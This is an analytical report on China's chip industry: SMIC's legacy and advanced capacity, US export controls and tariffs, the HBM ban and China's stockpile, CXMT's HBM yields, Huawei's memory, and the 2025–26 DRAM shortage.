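SMIC's figures combine legacy chips with the phone and AI processors it makes for Huawei on 7-nanometre-class processes. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of about 20,000 wafers a month for the main advanced process. SMIC reports total capacity equivalent to 1.12 million 200-millimetre wafers a month, or about 500,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers that advanced factories use. The advanced process would therefore account for around 4% of capacity.

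Advanced wafers must account for a larger share of SMIC's revenue than of its output, because they sell for far more. SMIC earns an average of about $2,270 per wafer, converted to the 300-millimetre size. If a 7-nanometre wafer sold for a hypothetical $9,000, 20,000 a month would bring in $540 million a quarter, or 17% of the company's revenue, and legacy chips would still provide most of its sales. The true figure is hard to check because SMIC has reported its 14-nanometre and 28-nanometre production together since 2023.

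The expansion under way is also mostly in legacy chips. SMIC has recently finished or is building four factories, in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing and Tianjin, which together would add about 340,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres and above. That is more than six times the capacity of Nexchip's new plant. SMIC spent over $7 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, when its revenue was $9.3 billion.

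### Did the controls push money into legacy chips?

Some critics argue that the export controls caused this expansion. After October 2022, a Chinese foundry could not easily equip an advanced factory, but it could still buy tools for a 28-nanometre one. State funds and companies therefore had good reason to invest in older chips. If the critics are right, American policy protected the lead in advanced chips but increased Chinese competition in older ones.

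SMIC announced its four factories between July 2020 and August 2022, so none of them can have been a response to the October 2022 rule. The United States had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with the strictest licensing terms for equipment needed only at 10 nanometres and below. That listing may have contributed to SMIC's decisions to build the three factories it announced afterwards.

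The idea that export controls diverted money into legacy chips fits Nexchip less well. Hefei founded the company in 2015 to supply the city's panel industry, seven years before the October 2022 rule. Nexchip's annual revenue had already passed 10 billion yuan in 2022. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue was 2.72 billion yuan, equivalent to about 10.9 billion a year. A worldwide chip shortage had raised sales in 2022, so this comparison understates how much the company's factories grew afterwards. Still, sales did not surge in the years when diverted money should have increased them.

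Demand from Chinese customers is a better-supported explanation for 2025. TrendForce said in *3Q25 Revenue Ranking among Top 10 Global Foundries* that a "China for China" trend put the country's foundries ahead of their peers. The research firm Counterpoint also credited local purchasing for growth of 16% at SMIC and 24% at Nexchip, Maruccia reported in *Chip foundry market hit $320 billion in 2025, driven by AI demand*. Chinese government subsidies for people who traded in old goods for new ones had also led to urgent chip orders in late 2024, according to I-Connect007's *Advanced Processes and Chinese Policies Drive 3Q24 Global Top 10 Foundry Revenue*.

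The controls may have encouraged this local buying. A Chinese company that has watched Huawei lose its foreign suppliers has reason to order from SMIC, even for a chip that no American rule covers. The controls could therefore have brought legacy foundries customers without redirecting any investment. This motive is difficult to separate from Beijing's policy of replacing foreign chips, which is older than the controls. Industry observers quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* say the shift to domestic chips will now continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Beijing would like Washington to believe this.

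Local buying explains much less of Nexchip's growth in 2026. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue from mainland customers rose by 12%, from Taiwanese customers by 21% and from customers elsewhere by 97%. Customers outside the mainland accounted for about 61% of the increase. Some of them design chips that end up in Chinese screens, so the figures show who ordered the chips, not necessarily who used them. But the figures fit poorly with the idea that Nexchip is growing mainly because Chinese companies have stopped buying abroad.

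The AI boom is probably the most important cause in 2026. Power-management chips for servers have taken up capacity in older factories around the world, leaving some foundries with less room for display drivers. TrendForce says display-driver orders returned to Nexchip in the second quarter as other foundries used their capacity for different products. TSMC is also reducing its older production. It has reportedly told customers it will close two small-wafer factories by the end of 2027, which could send more orders elsewhere. Electronics companies that fear shortages and price rises are also ordering early, and some of that demand may disappear once they have enough stock.

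SMIC and Hua Hong raised some prices by about 10%, and industry observers expected Vanguard to raise its prices by 4% to 8%. These increases made the Chinese foundries more profitable but gave them little advantage over competitors that were also charging more.

Diverted investment seems to be a minor cause of Nexchip's growth and a possible but unproven cause of SMIC's. A stronger test would compare what SMIC planned to spend on advanced factories before December 2020 with what it spent later, but SMIC does not publish its investment by process. Hsiao (2026) argues in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries can now fill their factories, raise prices and make money on older chips, largely from Chinese customers, but still depend on foreign lithography and high-end measuring equipment.

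### The American tariff case

Washington has responded to Chinese legacy chips mainly with tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate unfair foreign practices and impose duties in response. On 23 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, USTR opened an investigation into China's semiconductor policies. Jacobs explains in *US-China chip tensions cool as new semiconductor tariffs are delayed until 2027* that it focused on legacy chips because cars, telephone networks and military systems use them.

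Exactly a year later, USTR decided that China's effort to dominate the industry was "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce. It found labour practices that kept wages down and "massive and persistent" state support for companies, according to TRT World's *US delays China chip tariffs until 2027 despite 'unfair' practices*. Beijing rejected the decision and accused Washington of abusing tariffs to suppress Chinese industry. Hefei's role in Nexchip is a good example of the state support USTR described. However, the finding does not settle how much of China's growth such support caused, and USTR needed such a finding before it could impose a tariff.

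The new tariff is 0% until 23 June 2027. USTR must announce the later rate at least 30 days in advance, so companies may not know it until late May. Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?* suggests that the delay avoids disrupting the trade truce with China and lets President Trump set the rate in light of how it develops. That rate will be added to an existing duty on Chinese semiconductors, which began at 25% in August 2018 and rose to 50% in January 2025. Both duties apply to the same 18 tariff codes, which include silicon, wafers, transistors and integrated circuits.

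These codes cover only chips imported on their own, so neither duty applies directly to a Chinese display driver inside an imported television. SMIC's American customers supplied only 7.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $250 million, and they may have had many of those chips delivered to assembly plants in Asia. Even a very high rate would therefore do little direct harm to Chinese foundries unless the United States also taxed the chips inside finished goods.

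A broader tariff may take effect first. On 25 November 2026 USTR concluded separate cases on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) puts the proposed rate for Chinese goods at up to 10% or 20%, with some exemptions, while National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* mentions an alternative of up to 40%. The proposal covers goods in general, including finished products that contain Chinese chips unless USTR exempts them. USTR is taking written comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin hearings on 25 January.

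### Legacy chips in an AI data centre

An AI server needs many legacy chips besides its processors and memory. Most of them manage electricity. Power often reaches a server at around 48 volts, while an AI processor runs at less than one volt. At 0.8 volts, a processor that uses 1,000 watts draws 1,250 amps. Power-management chips and separate power transistors next to the processor lower the voltage and keep the supply steady as the workload changes. Foundries make many of the management chips on a process called BCD, which combines precise analogue circuits, digital logic and high-voltage transistors on one piece of silicon.

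SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, listed other uses when he discussed the company's second-quarter results. Memory and solid-state drives need power management. So do the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light to connect servers, which also need chips to send and receive the signals. Cooling systems need chips to drive their motors. Zhao said SMIC could not make enough of several of these products.

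China is far from the only source of legacy chips. Vanguard makes power-management chips in Taiwan, while Israel's Tower and America's GlobalFoundries make amplifiers and drivers for optical modules. The Chinese foundries SMIC and Hua Hong also sell most of their output to Chinese customers. Direct American purchases from Chinese foundries therefore look small, but buyers can depend on them without knowing it, because a power supply or optical module may contain Chinese chips.

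The best official assessment is a report that the US Commerce Department sent to the president in December 2025 and has not published. According to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026), the department found that every critical infrastructure sector, as well as the country's defence systems, relied on foreign sources for chips or chipmaking equipment. The report's known conclusion concerns foreign suppliers in general, including allies such as Taiwan and South Korea, so it is not evidence that American data centres need Chinese chips to run.

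Replacing a Chinese supplier could take time because customers normally retest a chip when a different factory starts making it. Small differences between production lines can affect how the chip works. Vanguard lost some sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 when a major customer for its power-management chips had trouble approving production at another factory. A shortage of a cheap chip can also delay an expensive server if no approved substitute is available.

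If Beijing ordered Chinese foundries to serve domestic customers first, foreign buyers would be affected more while factories are full. Zhao told reporters in November 2026 that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC had already given Chinese customers more of its capacity in the third quarter because their demand was growing faster. That was an ordinary commercial decision, but a government order would shift more capacity away from foreign buyers.

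Nexchip plays only a small part in supplying AI servers. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue from power-management and other chips, excluding display drivers and image sensors, fell by 14%, while its revenue from display drivers rose by 20%.

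## The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory and China's attempt to make its own

Until the end of 2024, Chinese designers of AI chips could buy HBM from South Korea. The American rule of 2 December 2024, which also redefined advanced DRAM, ended most of that trade. BIS argued that China's AI processors relied on imported HBM, so restricting the memory would slow their production. By the time the rule took effect, Chinese companies had bought millions of stacks. That stock is now running low, and CXMT is only beginning to make a modern replacement.

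### Which memory the rule covers

The rule measures how much data a stack delivers for the space it takes up. A seller divides the stack's bandwidth by its area and needs a licence if the result is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. With rough areas for typical products, the calculation looks like this:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X phone package | 85 | 180 | 0.5 |
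| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 | 120 | 10 |

If BIS had limited bandwidth alone, a chip designer could have stayed under the limit by using more, smaller stacks. The density test prevents this and also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards.

BIS wrote that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the limit, so the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the threshold as HBM2. Other accounts say the ban starts at HBM2E. The accounts probably differ because a licence exception covers stacks below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which on the figures above includes HBM2 but not HBM2E.

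The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* is too narrow to help a company like Huawei. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant. A Chinese-owned plant must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the memory stacks in them and must report any unexplained discrepancy above 1% to the bureau. The finished chip must also be too weak to fall under the controls on AI processors.

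Other sales need a licence. BIS presumes denial if the buyer is headquartered in China, even if the memory is going to its office in another country. It presumes approval for foreign companies' operations in China.

The HBM rule does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because the controls on AI chips cover the whole product. Washington can therefore let HBM into China by approving a processor that contains it. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) points out that the Trump administration did so when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which has much more memory bandwidth than Chinese alternatives.

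### The stockpile

The 31 December deadline for the tool controls also applied to HBM, though shipments in transit by 6 January could arrive as late as 3 February. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip makers and had plenty available for Chinese customers.

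Chinese buyers had started stocking up on high-bandwidth memory well before the December ban. According to Grunewald and Akula, American officials had been signalling the controls for nine months, and Huawei and Baidu used that time to buy about 6 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula value the final month's 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or at least $140 each.

Epoch AI has estimated how quickly Huawei used its share, assuming it received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 working Ascend 910B processors with four stacks each and 610,000 working 910Cs with eight each, for a total of about 6.1 million stacks. If 20% of chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used about 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left at the start of 2026.

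Patel and colleagues had expected Chinese companies to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI now expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Smuggling may explain part of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory let Huawei avoid using roughly 1.5 million stacks from the stockpile in 2025, and that smuggling will supply Huawei with at least 320,000 newer stacks in 2026. It calls these estimates highly speculative. In late November, unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) reported that China's foreign stocks were still gradually shrinking, so some of the stockpile evidently lasted into the autumn.

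The remaining Samsung stacks are also poorly suited to newer processors. Most are 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, while the smaller version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs four faster 24-gigabyte stacks. Huawei can keep using the old stacks in the 910C, but it needs another source of memory for the 950DT.

### How a factory makes HBM

Making HBM begins with ordinary DRAM technology, then adds several steps that phone or computer memory does not need:

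1. The factory makes the core dies, which hold the data. Each needs space for thousands of vertical wires, the through-silicon vias.
2. It etches a deep, narrow hole for each via, lines it and fills it with copper. BIS controls machines that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide at more than 7 micrometres a minute. Such a machine could make a hole 50 micrometres deep in about seven minutes.
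3. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half the width of a human hair. Another etch exposes the buried ends of the copper wires.
4. It tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and discards the bad ones.
5. It stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. Tiny solder bumps usually connect each die to the next.
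6. It fills the gaps between the dies, seals the stack and tests it again at full speed.

Manufacturers bond the dies in two main ways. One is to melt all the solder in the stack at once and then fill the gaps with liquid resin. The other is to put a film between the dies and press each one down with heat. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear which method CXMT uses.

Thin dies bend and crack easily. Heating makes the silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts, which can warp the stack or break a joint. More layers mean more joints, and the dies in the middle are harder to cool. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still have trouble with cracking and heat in their newest twelve-die stacks.

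### Where CXMT loses its output

Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 core dies work and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly. The overall yield is therefore about a quarter (0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245). At that rate, 1,000 core dies would produce about 30 working stacks, compared with 125 if there were no defects.

At such yields, CXMT has to test dies before stacking them. If it stacked eight untested dies, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400.

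CXMT loses more output at the wafer stage than in stacking, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking its major obstacle. Raising the share of working dies from 35% to 70% would double CXMT's output to about 61 stacks, while perfect stacking would raise it only to 43. Stacking matters more for taller products. If every added die carries the same risk, a 70% stacking yield for eight dies implies about 59% for twelve, and the overall yield falls to about 20%. The real figure could be lower, because heat and warping get worse as stacks get taller.

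Core dies for HBM are harder to make than ordinary DRAM because they are larger and must meet stricter performance requirements. Export controls may contribute to their low yield, as they may for CXMT's ordinary DRAM. The controls are less likely to explain the losses in assembly, because Epoch AI lists most machines for thinning, cutting, aligning and bonding wafers as uncontrolled or only lightly controlled, though machines that fill the vias are controlled. Patel and colleagues say CXMT can use older bonding machines at a slower pace without raising costs much. According to one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT probably already has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

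### From samples to limited production

CXMT started with HBM2, a generation South Korean companies had first made in 2016. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* described this as mass production, ahead of a 2026 target. The quantities must have been small. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of its revenue that year.

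In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples made on its 16-nanometre process to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. In June Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 reliably. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because its customers would want faster memory by 2027.

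CXMT had begun a trial run of HBM3E by about the start of September 2026. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, were testing the memory. In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that limited production would start within two months. About 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Wang and colleagues estimated a similar yield of 25% for HBM3, but HBM3E is a different product, and the sources did not say at which stage of production the yield was measured.

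In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and one modified to improve yield. One source expects the product to cost more than foreign equivalents. Chinese companies may still buy it, because HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT is about two years behind if measured by when production began. People familiar with the company put the gap at three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The larger estimate seems fairer, because CXMT has not yet matched the performance, yield or volume of the Korean companies, which have moved on to HBM4.

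### The forecasts for 2026

CXMT delivered HBM3E to customers in 2026, but only as samples and a small production run. Several forecasters had expected more. In September 2025 Chen, in *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*, relayed a prediction that CXMT would mass-produce HBM3E in 2026 and narrow the gap with the Korean companies to two years. According to some reports that autumn, CXMT's HBM3 yield was only slightly below Samsung's.

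Forecasts of total output varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Grunewald and Akula's best guess for all Chinese manufacturers was about 7 million. (They wrote "dies", but their calculation uses eight per processor, so they must have meant stacks.) In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Wuhan company, would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT processors, or around 960,000 stacks.

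Even Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. Epoch AI assumes that finished processors appear five months after a factory starts the wafers for their memory, so HBM3E that CXMT starts between October and December would reach finished processors in the spring of 2027. Huawei could still build large numbers of 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 if CXMT was making usable HBM3 earlier in the year, but the reports of delays give little reason to think so.

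More cautious forecasts were more accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) predicted that a lack of advanced equipment would keep holding China back. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* predicted volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027 and warned that stacking and packaging could limit supply.

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to increase its HBM capacity quickly from here:

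| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month | All its DRAM wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT will need much more packaging capacity to use all these wafers. It has worked with Tongfu, a large Chinese packaging company whose filings mention packaging for DRAM and flash but not HBM. CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT wants the plant ready by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. These units are probably wafers, since that would match Wang and colleagues' estimate of CXMT's HBM capacity, and 30,000 stacks a month would be very little for such an expensive plant.

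### Why ordinary DRAM pays better

CXMT cannot use the same wafer for both HBM and ordinary computer or phone memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM delivers more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT would therefore have to charge over three times as much per gigabyte of HBM to earn the same revenue from a wafer, and more to cover the cost of stacking and of stacks that fail. With ordinary memory in short supply, Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's profit margins on it are much higher than on HBM.

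In its share prospectus, CXMT said it planned to spend 20.5 billion yuan on upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion yuan on longer-term research. The prospectus did not mention HBM. Given the Shanghai plant, this is only weak evidence that CXMT has no interest in HBM. A company hoping to stay off the Entity List also has reason not to disclose plans for memory that Washington has restricted.

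The Chinese government has a stronger interest in HBM than CXMT's ordinary shareholders do, because the HBM shortage limits how many AI processors China can make. Wang and colleagues estimate that state investment vehicles together hold well over 30% of CXMT, even after its listing. They treat the company as a strategic asset and factor government pressure into their forecast that it will make 100,000 HBM wafers a month by 2028. If CXMT used a fifth of its wafers for HBM, it would give up a fifth of its ordinary DRAM and get less than a third as many bits of HBM in return.

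Besides government pressure, CXMT may have commercial reasons to make HBM. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, so they may be willing to pay CXMT a high price for HBM. Alibaba owns nearly 4% of CXMT and would gain from a reliable supply of HBM for its T-Head processors. And if ordinary DRAM prices fall, CXMT will give up less profit by switching wafers to HBM.

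### Huawei's unnamed supplier

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it had developed two kinds of HBM for its Ascend 950 processors. According to Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology*, HiBL 1.0, used in the 950PR, holds 128 gigabytes and transfers 1.6 terabytes a second. HiZQ 2.0, used in the 950DT, is faster and holds 144 gigabytes. Huawei has no memory factory and has not said who makes either one.

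CXMT is the most obvious candidate because of its size. Grunewald and Akula also think Huawei could be making the memory with partners. XMC has experience bonding wafers together and left YMTC's control in July 2026. Huawei had reportedly chosen it as its main partner for HBM, and in early 2024 XMC began building a line for 3,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line had started production, but Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies it all to Huawei.

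Two smaller memory makers with links to Huawei do not appear to make HBM. Fujian Jinhua seemed close to collapse after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2018. It now produces 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month of an older kind of DRAM and sells about 90% of its output to Huawei. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company that Huawei reportedly backs, is still building a 28-nanometre DRAM line. The memory analyst Jim Handy doubts that a 28-nanometre process could make HBM.

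### What kind of memory the 950PR uses

Huawei describes HiBL 1.0 memory as HBM, as did Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) when Huawei launched a card containing the 950PR in March. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR. If Huawei is right, someone in China was already making HBM in large quantities at the start of 2026, when CXMT was having trouble with samples.

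Epoch AI points to a purported photograph of the 950PR in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM, which needs very short connections. It also argues that CXMT could not have made enough HBM. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of these processors in 2026.

CXMT's wafer figures support the argument about supply. One of its current DDR5 wafers holds about 2,100 gigabytes before subtracting defective chips. If an HBM wafer holds a third as much, the 5,000 HBM wafers a month that CXMT was running at the end of 2025 would supply enough memory for about 27,000 processors a month with perfect yields, or fewer than 7,000 at a 25% yield. CXMT could supply all 750,000 processors with LPDDR using less than 2% of its total capacity, assuming that an LPDDR wafer holds as much as a DDR5 wafer and 80% of the chips work.

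The card's specifications suggest the same conclusion. It has 112 gigabytes of memory and moves up to 1.4 terabytes a second, both exactly seven-eighths of the figures for the full 950PR processor. The simplest explanation is that the processor has eight memory modules and the card uses seven. Each module would then hold 16 gigabytes and deliver 200 gigabytes a second, less than an ordinary HBM2 stack delivers. CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X could reach that speed with 150 data wires, while a standard HBM stack has 1,024.

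TrendForce, citing the Chinese site Mydrivers, also distinguishes between the two products, calling HiZQ a proprietary HBM technology and HiBL a "memory system" that costs less than solutions based on HBM3E. Epoch AI allows for a third possibility, a custom CXMT design somewhere between HBM and standard DRAM.

Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as HBM. Under the American definition, a module that delivers 200 gigabytes a second is controlled HBM only if it covers less than 100 square millimetres. Huawei can call a wide, custom DRAM module HBM without having solved the problems of making tall stacks. The available evidence suggests that the memory is something like LPDDR, though only a teardown could settle the question.

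### The next design

Huawei will present a more ambitious memory at an engineering conference in San Francisco on 16 February 2027. The title of its paper describes a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. More connections would let Huawei reach the same total speed with slower wires. For example, 4,096 wires at 4 billion bits a second each would carry about 2 terabytes a second, the same as 2,048 wires at 8 billion. Barrientos notes in *Huawei Says It Can Beat Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron* that the conference programme does not give the design's speed, capacity, power consumption or yield.

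The paper describes joining five whole wafers directly through copper contacts, without solder bumps. This allows very dense connections, and YMTC and XMC both have experience with similar bonding. But the factory cannot discard bad dies before stacking, because the wafers are bonded whole. If 90% of the dies on every wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will have no bad dies, even if the bonding is perfect. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM3 dies, the figure would be about 0.5%. Huawei would need much higher die yields, or a way to work around faulty parts of a stack, before it could make this memory in quantity.

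Huawei's next flagship processor, the Ascend 960DT, will probably not depend on the new design. It is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will have up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, with a bandwidth of up to 9.6 terabytes a second. According to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026), Huawei has reportedly told some customers that Samsung and SK Hynix made a considerable share of the processor's HBM.

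## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 and CXMT's gain in market share

In late 2024 CXMT was selling DDR4, a generation of computer memory then going out of date, for about half of what South Korean makers charged. Some Chinese DDR4 cost 5% less than chips that dealers had salvaged from old equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory makers are dumping DDR4 memory on the market*. By the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's gross margin was almost 90%. It had moved to newer products and expanded its factories, but the main change was a worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM.

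### Cheap DDR4 and its disappearance

CXMT was trying to win customers in a shrinking market where industrial buyers were wary of Chinese DRAM. Its expansion had also created a surplus of LPDDR4X, an older phone memory. Samsung planned to cut its output and prices in response, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Exacerbates Competitions in China's Mobile DRAM Market* (2024). Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's gross margin for 2024 was −4.7%, so on average its chips sold for slightly less than they cost to make. In February 2025 a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $1.458 on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. The price was falling, which TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025) attributed to CXMT's plentiful supply.

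In early 2025, the low prices led Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to consider ending DDR3 and DDR4 production by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Leading DRAM makers may stop producing DDR4 and DDR3 by late 2025* warned that this could cause shortages.

CXMT was leaving DDR4 too. According to TrendForce, the newer DDR5 sold for 54% more than DDR4 in August 2024, up from 37% six months earlier. DIGITIMES reported that a sudden change of policy late that year had also forced CXMT to switch. By May 2025, the price in China of 8-gigabit chips from the Taiwanese maker Nanya had risen from just over $1 to $2.50.

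The contract price that large buyers pay under regular agreements for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose from $1.35 at the end of January 2025 to $11.50 a year later, according to The Korea Herald's *CXMT halves DDR4 prices as YMTC gains ground in NAND*. The price rose partly because so many suppliers had left the market, driven out in part by CXMT's earlier discounts. But newer kinds of DRAM also became scarce, mainly because of AI data centres.

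### How AI demand spread to ordinary memory

The three leading manufacturers first moved capacity into HBM. An HBM wafer holds about a third as many bits as an ordinary one, so a company that switches 15 of every 100 wafers to HBM makes 15% less ordinary memory and about 10% fewer bits in total.

Demand for ordinary server memory then grew too. Companies were using more of their computing power for inference, the running of trained models for users, and cloud providers added general-purpose servers to support it. The providers had mostly been buying HBM and the largest server modules, but now they wanted standard modules in many sizes, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

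AI agents increased this demand further. An agent searches files, runs programs and coordinates other software, and much of this work runs on a server's general-purpose processor (CPU). AI data centres used to have about four AI chips for each CPU. The ratio has fallen to two and is heading towards one, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes the same shift towards more CPUs.

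Demand for HBM explains only part of the shortage. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary DDR memory rose by 500% and from LPDDR by almost 400%. Buyers were competing directly for the kinds of memory that CXMT makes.

Memory manufacturers could not expand production quickly enough. By November 2025 their stocks were almost gone, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), and Counterpoint does not expect most of the important new factories to open until 2028. TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn* reports that cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure supplies, which forced other buyers to pay more too. Phone and computer makers were less able to accept these prices. Xiaomi lowered its shipment targets and arranged its 2026 memory supply in advance, while Chinese memory makers picked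 up smaller customers neglected by the leading manufacturers, according to Caixin Global's *Memory Shortage Creates Space for China's Lesser-Known Chipmakers* (2025).

World DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later. By then the average price was $1.90 a gigabit, so the 16 gigabytes of memory in an ordinary laptop would cost about $243.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when it expects their total capital spending to rise by 50%. These forecasts imply that spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, would fall by about 10% in 2027. That seems unlikely during a building boom, so the 68% figure may be too high.

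Price rises are slowing. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, compared with the 58% to 63% it forecast for the second quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives two reasons. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy, and phone and computer makers can hardly absorb further increases. Wang and colleagues nonetheless expect the shortage to deepen, with supply falling short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low-to-mid-teens percentage in 2027.

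### CXMT's share of the market

CXMT's share of DRAM revenue more than doubled in the year to mid-2026 and then slipped. The Counterpoint figures below come from Park (2026), *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share*, and 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The TrendForce figures come from Evertiq (2026), *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*.

| Source | Measure | Period | CXMT's share |
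|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Revenue | Second quarter, 2025 | 4% |
| Counterpoint | Revenue | Third quarter, 2025 | 5% |
| Counterpoint | Revenue | First quarter, 2026 | 8% |
| Counterpoint | Revenue | Second quarter, 2026 | 10% |
| Counterpoint | Revenue | Third quarter, 2026 | 9% |
| TrendForce | Revenue | First quarter, 2026 | 7.6% |
| TrendForce | Revenue | Second quarter, 2026 | 9.5% |
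| Wang and colleagues | Bits | 2025 | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Bits | 2027 (forecast) | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Capacity | 2025 | 11% or 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Capacity | 2027 (forecast) | 17% |

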